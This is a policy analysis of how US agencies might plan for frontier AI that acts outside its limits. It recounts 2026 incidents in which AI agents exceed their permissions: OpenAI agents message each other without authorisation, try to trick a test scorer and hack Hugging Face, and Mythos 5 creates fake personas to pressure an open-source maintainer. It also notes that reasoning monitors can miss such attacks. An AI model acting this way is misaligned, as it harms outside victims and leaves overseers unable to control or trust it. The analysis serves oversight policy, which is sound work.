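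About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, exchanged messages without OpenAI's authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were trying to cheat by finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most agents already had the answers by then, but they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

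The agents caused limited harm. They ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, stole passwords and other credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff repaired it, but the people in charge did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents were in contact again by 8 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19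 July, and the company linked it to the attack a day later.

OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack OpenAI's infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both figures are OpenAI's own. The company improved the monitor partly by studying this incident, so the monitor might still miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

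The independent inquiry was narrow. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They read about 1,300 records of agents at work and took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another one, so they could not establish why it had missed the warnings in May.

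In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits even more alarming than the attack. Their complaint is fair, though they criticize the system more than the researchers. Under that system, the company under investigation decides what the investigators may examine.

### The British test

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing seven models on simulated networks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 test runs, models had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

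In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Staff stopped all the tests within about an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

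The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also switched off safeguards against hacking to find out the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route. These conditions make the incident less alarming as a guide to how models behave for ordinary customers. But they are normal in testing, and any American agency that tests models for hacking will be tempted to use them.

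Mythos 5 had described its targets as invented characters, so it may have attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked every time, although it usually said when questioned separately that an attack would harm someone real. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

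Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when questioned, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but this may be partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing it.

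Järviniemi and colleagues' most important finding for a federal plan is that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning might have missed its attacks, because the model often justified them with bad arguments that the target was not real. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at Anthropic for the same reason. Besides monitors that read what models write about their intentions, a plan therefore needs people to watch what models do, as the institute's security team did when it noticed the data leaving.

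Anthropic found four incidents in its hacking tests, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The company searched its other records and found nothing similar or worse.

### What a federal plan could add

The attack on Hugging Face triggered no legal duty to report it. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents only if the incidents risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

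A federal plan could set a lower and simpler trigger by requiring a developer to report whenever its model enters someone else's system without permission, whether during a test, in internal use or after release. This rule would cover both July incidents if it also included attempts. It would produce more reports than the state laws do, but officials could sort minor cases from serious ones and might learn from the minor ones which safeguards are failing.

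Reports from victims would also help. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face told the police about the attack. But the police are unlikely to know how to trace an attack to a particular company's model. A federal duty officer could have called every frontier developer on 16 July and asked them to check. OpenAI might then have discovered its agents three days sooner, before they took over its research cluster.

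Developers also need to be able to stop a model quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The government could ask every developer to adopt a similar rule and to name someone who can stop a model at any hour. Without a new law, the federal official could only ask for a shutdown, but a company would need a good reason to refuse if, for example, its model were attacking a hospital.

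A shutdown works only if the developer still controls the computers running the model. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests. If a model copied its own weights to another company's servers, it would be as hard to stop as a stolen one. Protecting weights guards against both theft and self-copying, so a single set of security standards could cover both.

The standards would need to require more than most companies do now. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit nuclear plants and other high-risk systems, told Booth that the isolated environments companies use to test models are notoriously insecure. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. AI developers could do the same for their most dangerous tests, though some tests are useful only if the model can download tools or look things up.

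Britain's institute has changed its own rules, and CAISI and the NSA could adopt the same changes immediately, without waiting for Congress. The institute's staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and they check that each task can be solved as intended. They are also building monitoring that can block a model during a test. These measures could reduce the risk that Heron attacks a real water plant while the government is testing whether it can.

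Checks before internal use would cover models that Executive Order 14409 does not. The order covers models that a developer offers for review before release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to release. Booth notes that no laws cover the security of internal use either. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. But the most worrying behaviour appeared after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

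The institute therefore wants developers to rely less on a single test beforehand and more on introducing a model in stages, monitoring it and renewing its permission to operate. A federal plan could ask Larkfield to notify CAISI before using Heron internally, start with a small group of employees, and get approval from its safety staff before each expansion. This would take longer than one review but give the company several chances to find a problem that no short test would reveal.

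### Control of the government's own AI

Federal documents already discuss keeping AI under control, but mostly AI that the government uses. In NSPM-11, the White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and requires it of the AI that national-security agencies adopt. Its fact sheet likewise applies the term to "fielded" systems. These requirements don't cover a model that Larkfield is testing in its own laboratory.

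The memorandum's definition of AI incident response is similarly limited to AI systems that perform worse than they should, lose data or come under attack. OpenAI's agents were performing very well, and the main victim was another company. An official could perhaps make the attack fit by calling it a technical malfunction, but a plan should not depend on such a generous reading.

Military AI systems need their own shutdown plan. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement is sensible, since a commander should not lose a system during an operation because its supplier objects. But if Heron acted outside its limits on a military network, Larkfield might have to wait for permission to stop it. The government would need an official who could immediately give that permission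 or stop Heron without the company's help.

Rosen and Covino suggest giving each AI agent on federal networks an identifier, so that agencies can limit what it may do, track its activity and withdraw its access. Agencies could then more easily stop one faulty agent without switching off the others. Identifiers would help less against an agent that found someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agent did.

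### A national-security problem or a research problem?

People who think developers should deal with loss of control themselves can point out that the known attacks on outsiders happened in unusual conditions. Companies and testers had asked models to hack, removed some of their safeguards and given them very hard tasks. The attacks were aimed at getting better test results rather than gaining power. Britain's institute warned that it had seen only a few such events and could not tell how likely they were elsewhere.

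The remedies are also mostly technical. Developers have to learn to train models that stop when a task is impossible and respect limits over long periods of work. No federal agency knows how to do this, and a regulation based on today's methods might soon be out of date. OpenAI has already changed its training and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. An agency that demanded reports on every strange result might take staff away from that work and discourage companies from looking for problems.

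Others think the government already has to treat loss of control as a security problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Booth that if nobody could contain this model, much more powerful ones would be a bigger worry. Models also misbehave outside hacking tests. Booth reports that OpenAI shut down another internal model after it escaped its restricted environment, and that a researcher at Anthropic learned of unauthorised access by Mythos when the model emailed him. An unnamed OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening at the company for some time.

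The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not know for days whether a criminal, a foreign government or an American company's model is responsible. If the target were a military network or a power grid during a crisis with China, officials might blame the wrong country. Developers cannot manage this danger alone, so intelligence agencies would have to help identify the attacker. They could do it much faster if developers had to tell them when a model acted outside its limits.

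The disagreement is partly about what "national security" means. Developers are best placed to research how to train models that respect their limits, but the government is already responsible for protecting a hospital from an attack by a model, whatever caused it. The plan can therefore begin with reporting, contacts who can be reached and safer government tests. Officials can take these steps without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. Compulsory checks on internal models would be more intrusive and need stronger evidence, such as cases where models running with their normal safeguards attacked outsiders.

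## Which agency should lead

A developer with an incident to report needs to know which agency to call. In late 2024 that was nearly always the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department. Two years later it depended on the type of danger, and several agencies had grounds to lead on hacking.

### One main contact in 2024

President Biden gave the institute this role in NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute was to run voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. It would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could do harm on its own.

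Biden left the most secret subjects to agencies that already handled them. The Energy Department would lead all testing of AI models for nuclear risks. The NSA had 120 days to develop quick, classified tests of how much a model could help hackers. Homeland Security would contribute its knowledge of biological and chemical threats.

Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute had to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether the models needed fixing, and how good the tests were.

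Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary developer, had submitted its model Heron under this arrangement. In secret tests, the Energy Department would have assessed Heron's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the NSA would have assessed its hacking skill. Larkfield would still have dealt mainly with one office, the institute, which would have given it the government's advice. Larkfield could have ignored that advice, because Biden gave the institute no power over developers. He also did not specify who would settle a disagreement between the institute and the NSA.

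In November 2024 the institute began chairing a task force on national-security testing, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. But the arrangement was barely tried under Biden, who designed it. He left office a month before the earliest deadline for building new tests, 21 February 2025. NSM-25 formally stayed in force until June 2026, though it is unclear how much of it Trump's agencies carried out. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence for or against having a single main contact.

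### A new name and a narrower mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept most of its security work. It remained industry's main contact for testing and still led unclassified tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons.

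Lutnick did change the rest of the job. He dropped discrimination, privacy and free expression, which Biden had wanted the tests to cover where appropriate. He told CAISI to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and covert political influence. He also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which fits poorly with its job of measuring how dangerous that technology is.

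The AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed CAISI's lead. The White House wanted it to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks together with their developers and the agencies with expertise in each type of weapon. That September, CAISI reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Because CAISI published the result, a hospital could use it when choosing a model. The NSA could have run the same test but would have been less likely to publish the numbers.

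CAISI's lead role depended on an announcement and a policy paper. Congress had not established the office in law, so the president could give its work to other agencies without anyone's approval.

### How Trump spread the work in June 2026

Trump did much of this in Executive Order 14409, which put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, made CISA responsible for defending civilian federal networks, and had the NSA Director decide which models to review. He did not mention CAISI in the order.

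Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies. It contains a long list of tasks, most of them due within 90 or 120 days. Besides the security partnerships with developers, they were:

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| Issue a policy on AI in national-security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director | 3 September |
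| Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 3 September |
| Plan access to advanced computing, including a test range for national-security AI | President's science adviser; budget director | 3 September |
| Speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence; agencies with intelligence units | 3 October |
| Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Director of National Intelligence; Secretaries of War and Energy; NSA Director | 3 October |
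| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 3 October |
| Develop an AI curriculum for national-security staff | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with basic security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA Director | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing national-security AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

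Other tasks have no deadline. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The Energy Department must use its Genesis Mission to apply AI to national-security work.

It is unclear how many of the tasks with deadlines the agencies have finished. They could have met the deadlines without publishing anything, because the annex is classified and White House officials review the strategy and the testing methods before any publication.

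*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two June documents as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". That description fits the executive order better than the memorandum, which is mostly about speeding up military and intelligence use of AI. The test range and the standard testing methods are for AI that the government uses, so a model like Heron might go on sale without being tested with either.

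The memorandum also left a gap in the rules on dealing with developers. Trump used it to rescind NSM-25, ending the duty to share test results with CAISI and CAISI's role in passing findings to developers. He did not give either job to anyone else, and the memorandum does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department.

In practice, some of the work stayed with Commerce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the department manages the voluntary reviews of new models and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. This is probably because CAISI already had testers and company contacts. It is unclear how these reviews fit with the NSA's classified benchmark.

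CAISI's chain of command also became harder to follow. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the office with him. According to Reuters, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross under the plan to transfer them to the White House, and a White House official mentioned problems with coordination. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about their independence.

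A direct line to the White House could help by getting an alarming test result to someone who can act on it. An informal line is riskier because if a political aide asked testers to soften a finding about Heron, there might be no record of it. CAISI had also stopped publishing research that outsiders could compare with the official account.

### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the administration needed a coordinator for all this but was slow to choose one. On 29 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that it was unclear whether an AI chief and a task force were still White House priorities. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media.

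Four officials lead President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is an under secretary in the Department of War. Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor, runs the government's personnel office. The fourth is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

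Trump asked the force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. It must consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This list is much wider than the one in the White House's March request to Congress, which named only the developers.

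The force's powers are less clear. Trump specified none when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), and it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its leaders can use the powers of their own offices and make recommendations to the president, but as a task force they cannot order Larkfield to hold Heron back.

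CISA's absence is the strangest feature of the force's membership. When Congress created CISA in 2018, it gave the agency's director the job of coordinating national efforts to protect critical infrastructure. Geller reports that the force has a similar job. CISA's staff know the people who run water plants and power grids, and the force will have to borrow those contacts or build its own.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which began a 120-day period of work that ends on 12 February 2027. The president's council of science advisers will write a report for it on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026)). Clayton told CNBC that the task force had also set up protocols and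 committees at the meeting (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026)). The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

The leaders divided some of the work. Clayton follows the intelligence agencies, while Kupor planned to start by consulting people in energy, manufacturing, security and finance. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems.

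Such a system could fill one of the largest gaps in federal planning. But Michael's department also buys AI from these companies, and they may not want to report a failure to a major customer first. Britain and the United States have dealt with a similar problem in aviation by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to a body that does not license them, which makes pilots more willing to report.

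Stan reported that the force has already dealt with one case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that late notification, poor fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not set a deadline for notification or specify a penalty. The force does not seem to have published any recommendations by early December, when about ten weeks of its 120 days remained.

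Its members may find it hard to agree. According to Curi, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael worries that rules could slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules written now could have unintended consequences, and that AI regulation might end up divided among agencies. That might work for a bank's lending software, which bank regulators understand, but it would work less well for Heron, because bank regulators can't test for nerve agents.

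*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, which would give companies part of the task force's job. Clayton knows a similar arrangement from his time at the SEC, which supervises FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Federal law effectively requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the SEC can overrule it. If companies set up an AI body without a new law, no agency could overrule it and no company would have to join, so Larkfield could leave as soon as membership became inconvenient.

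### The case for the NSA

The NSA has the best claim to lead on hacking and codebreaking because it has skilled hackers and knows what foreign spies target. Its staff can also build a test from a secret attack without revealing it. CAISI could not easily match this knowledge even with a much larger budget.

The NSA's main weakness is a conflict of interest like the one it has over flaws in encryption. A model that is too dangerous to release may be very useful for spying, and the Director who judged the danger would also want to use the model. The agency's record gives reason to worry. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had helped design. Cryptographers soon suspected a hidden weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had inserted the weakness deliberately.

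This history also matters for sales abroad. A European bank might hesitate to use Heron if the NSA had examined it alone for a month. Inspectors from outside the agency could reduce the suspicion, but they would need access to the tests that the NSA most wants to keep secret.

### The case for CAISI

CAISI can explain its work to the people who have to act on it. Larkfield's engineers can repair a weakness faster if they can read the test that found it, and most of them could not read a classified test. Companies and foreign governments can also check and adopt an open method.

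NIST has done this successfully before. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new cipher and attack each other's designs. Two Belgians designed the winning cipher, now called AES, and people trust it partly because of those public attacks.

CAISI's main weakness is its lack of protection from its own superiors. In less than 18 months, an official renamed it, a president left it out of two major security documents, and the White House made plans to take some of its senior staff. Such an office would find it difficult to tell the administration that a favoured company's model was unsafe. Congress could protect CAISI by establishing it in law, giving its director a fixed term, and requiring it to send its findings to Congress as well as the president. CAISI would also need more people, since it is far too small for its current work.

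### The case for the Energy Department

The Energy Department is the natural choice to lead on nuclear weapons because it has weapons scientists. Its laboratories also work on biology, chemistry and computer security, so it covers more of the dangers than any other candidate. The government could test a copy of Heron on the laboratories' supercomputers without relying on Larkfield's servers.

The department also knows how to respond to emergencies. Its Nuclear Emergency Support Team keeps scientists ready to travel to a suspected nuclear device or a radiation accident. A similar team for AI might send specialists to a power company whose network a model had entered, or to a developer that could not work out what its model was doing.

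The Energy Department's main weakness as a lead agency is that it also promotes AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, and NSPM-11 directs it to find national-security uses for AI, including through partnerships with companies. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics persuaded Congress that the commission was neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. Much of the commission's other work later passed to the Energy Department.

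The objection also applies to Commerce, because it exists largely to help American business. But the objection is stronger for Energy, whose scientists would be testing the products of companies they also work with.

### The case for a White House body

A White House body could settle disagreements among the other three candidates, which cannot give each other orders. If CAISI found Heron safe and the NSA disagreed, the White House could decide, because both agencies ultimately answer to the president. The body could also move quickly and bring in any department needed to address a new danger.

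Its main weakness is that it has few people or powers of its own. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush appointed Tom Ridge to coordinate domestic security from the White House. Ridge had a small staff and no control over other agencies' budgets, and he declined to testify formally to Congress because he was a presidential adviser. Within 14 months Bush had signed a law creating the Department of Homeland Security, and Ridge became its first head.

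Clayton's position is somewhat stronger than Ridge's was. The Senate confirmed him, Congress can call him to testify, and he already coordinates 17 other intelligence organisations. But he also brings a difficulty that Ridge did not, because an intelligence chief now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. His staff's habit of secrecy suits the study of foreign laboratories but is much less suited to public rules, which companies and voters need to read.

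A task force can also disappear when a president loses interest or leaves office. Larkfield would be reluctant to build its safety procedures around a task force that might not exist when its next model is ready.

### Who tests, who decides and who acts

The table shows federal roles as of December 2026. An agency "tests" if it measures the danger, "decides" if it makes an official ruling on a model, and "acts" if it works to prevent or limit the harm. The Commerce column includes CAISI, the rest of NIST and the export-control bureau.

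| Danger | NSA | Commerce | Energy | CISA | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tests, decides | Tests, decides | None clear | Acts | Treasury acts |
| Codebreaking | Tests, acts | Tests, acts | None clear | Acts | None clear |
| Biological weapons | None clear | Tests | Testing duty unclear | None clear | Health department acts |
| Chemical weapons | None clear | Tests, acts | Testing duty unclear | None clear | Health department acts |
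| Nuclear weapons | None clear | Supports testing | Testing duty unclear; acts | None clear | None clear |
| Theft or copying of a model | Acts | None clear | Acts | Acts | FBI and Director of National Intelligence act |
| Model acting outside its limits | None clear | Testing duty unclear | None clear | None clear | Department of War is to build a reporting system |

Most dangers have someone to test for them and someone to limit the damage. The largest gap is between those two steps, where only the hacking row lists any agency that makes decisions about a particular model. For hacking, two agencies' decisions overlap. The NSA Director can rule that Heron is a covered frontier model, which leads to a voluntary review. The export-control bureau can make Larkfield suspend Heron, as it did with Anthropic's models, whatever the NSA has ruled. No public rule requires them to consult each other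 first.

The bureau might be able to use the same power against a model that helps make weapons. But no published document assigns it that job or specifies when CAISI should report a worrying result to it. If CAISI found that Heron could design a nerve agent, getting the warning to the right official might depend on somebody at Commerce knowing whom to call.

Testing overlaps too. Larkfield could have both the NSA and CAISI test Heron for much the same hacking abilities. Some duplication is useful if the teams compare results, because one may catch what another misses. NSM-25 required this, but no public rule does now.

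The bottom row, which covers models that act outside their limits, is the emptiest. Most officials in 2024 saw this as a theoretical worry, though Biden did ask the institute to test for it. The attack on Hugging Face made the risk obvious, but there is still no federal agency clearly responsible for it.

### One lead or several?

The best argument for a single lead agency is that one model can pose several dangers. Heron may be good at both hacking and chemistry, and delaying it because of one also delays everything else it can do. A single agency could weigh these effects together and give Larkfield one answer. The public would also know whom to blame for a bad decision.

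No agency has the expertise to handle all national-security planning for frontier AI. Moving weapons designers, codebreakers and disease specialists into one office would take years and would weaken the agencies they left. A single lead agency's mistakes would also affect every part of the planning. If the lead underestimated a new kind of danger, no other agency would have the standing to object.

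The government already divides the work among agencies in other emergencies. Under a 2016 directive from President Obama, the FBI investigated serious cyberattacks, Homeland Security helped the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplied intelligence. The agencies used this arrangement in December 2020, after Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, and formed a joint group within days. The Government Accountability Office later found that the group had improved coordination, though agencies still shared information slowly and with difficulty.

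The experience with AI is shorter and less encouraging. Nobody in government was ready to call every developer when Hugging Face came under attack in July 2026. In December, two months after Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, federal agencies were still giving the public mixed messages about the threat to encryption. CAISI's staff had to deal with Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross while the office had no permanent leader. These episodes show poor coordination, but not that a single agency would have done better, since none had the knowledge to handle all three.

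Several lead agencies under a coordinator therefore look like the better choice, if the coordinator has written rules to enforce. The NSA could lead on hacking and codebreaking, the Energy Department on nuclear weapons, and CAISI on biology, chemistry and models that act outside their limits, with help from departments with expertise in each. CAISI could also be the developers' main contact again, so that Larkfield makes one call and the government works out which other agencies need to know. For this to work, agencies would have to share their results with CAISI, as NSM-25 required.

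The coordinator would settle disagreements between agencies and would need a deadline for doing so. Suppose the NSA wanted to delay Heron and CAISI did not. The White House might have three days to choose, and Larkfield would be asked to wait until then. The overruled agency should be able to record its objection and send it to Congress, which would make it harder for officials to suppress a bad test result for political reasons.

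Some incidents will not clearly belong to any one agency. If Heron broke into a vaccine laboratory, officials might not know for days whether they were dealing with a hacker, a bioweapons plot or a model that had gone beyond its instructions. A plan could have the first agency to receive the report lead until the coordinator chooses another. That agency might turn out to be the wrong one, but it would start working on the problem within the first hour.

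## Whether voluntary cooperation with developers is enough

Any lead agency will depend on developers to tell it what their models can do and when something has gone wrong. Since 2024 the government has mostly requested this information rather than required it. In June 2026 it also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a few months after a contract dispute between the company and the Defense Department. These episodes give some idea of what cooperation and compulsion can achieve and how each affects a developer's willingness to share bad news.

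### The testing agreements

According to MeriTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the office that is now CAISI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

The companies give CAISI a lot of access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they frequently provide models with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who got past them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

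Voluntary cooperation can work well. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the user's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it repaired the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. But cooperation was easy in this case, because the repair was quick and OpenAI did not have to give up any sales. It would be harder for a company to accept a finding that its best model should stay off the market for six months.

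NIST describes the results of testing as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix what the testers find. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period, a duty to submit every model, a promise to hold back a release that worries the testers, or a penalty for a company that withdraws. Rosen and Covino pointed out that the agreements seem to cover only models that a company plans to release, which would exclude the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

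The agreements also support sharing information, but a company can share only what the right people in it know. OpenAI had a testing agreement throughout the summer of 2026, but the people in charge could not tell CAISI what their staff had noticed in May while they did not know about it themselves.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies, although both attended the August meeting where developers accepted the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409. It is encouraging that no leading American developer seems to have publicly refused a government test, but nobody knows what a company would do if it expected to fail one.

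### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By December the White House was listing SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had bought. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

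The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
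- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Suppose Larkfield had signed. Its controls should detect Heron leaving a test network. If they are broken, the internal team should find the fault, and the auditor should catch it if the team doesn't. The board committee can then insist that managers pay for a repair. This arrangement is sensible, but it fails if the people who notice a problem cannot make anyone act.

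OpenAI seems to have had that problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord calls for giving oversight staff enough power to do their job. But the text is only about a page long, so each company can decide whether that includes the power to stop a training run. The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

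The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but did not commit to supporting any. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

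The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to enforce a small part of the accord. It can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, and has often done so over privacy. But the accord's promises are so loose that it would be hard to prove a company had broken one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and, as Duball noted, left out the FTC.

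### What has followed the accord

The signatories had set no deadlines in September. On 3 December they met leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
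| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

This is progress, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met at least some of the deadlines. It is also quick by the standards of federal policy. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also arrive a month before there are any standards for them to check. Each company appears to write its own minimum standards, so Larkfield could pass an audit by setting low ones.

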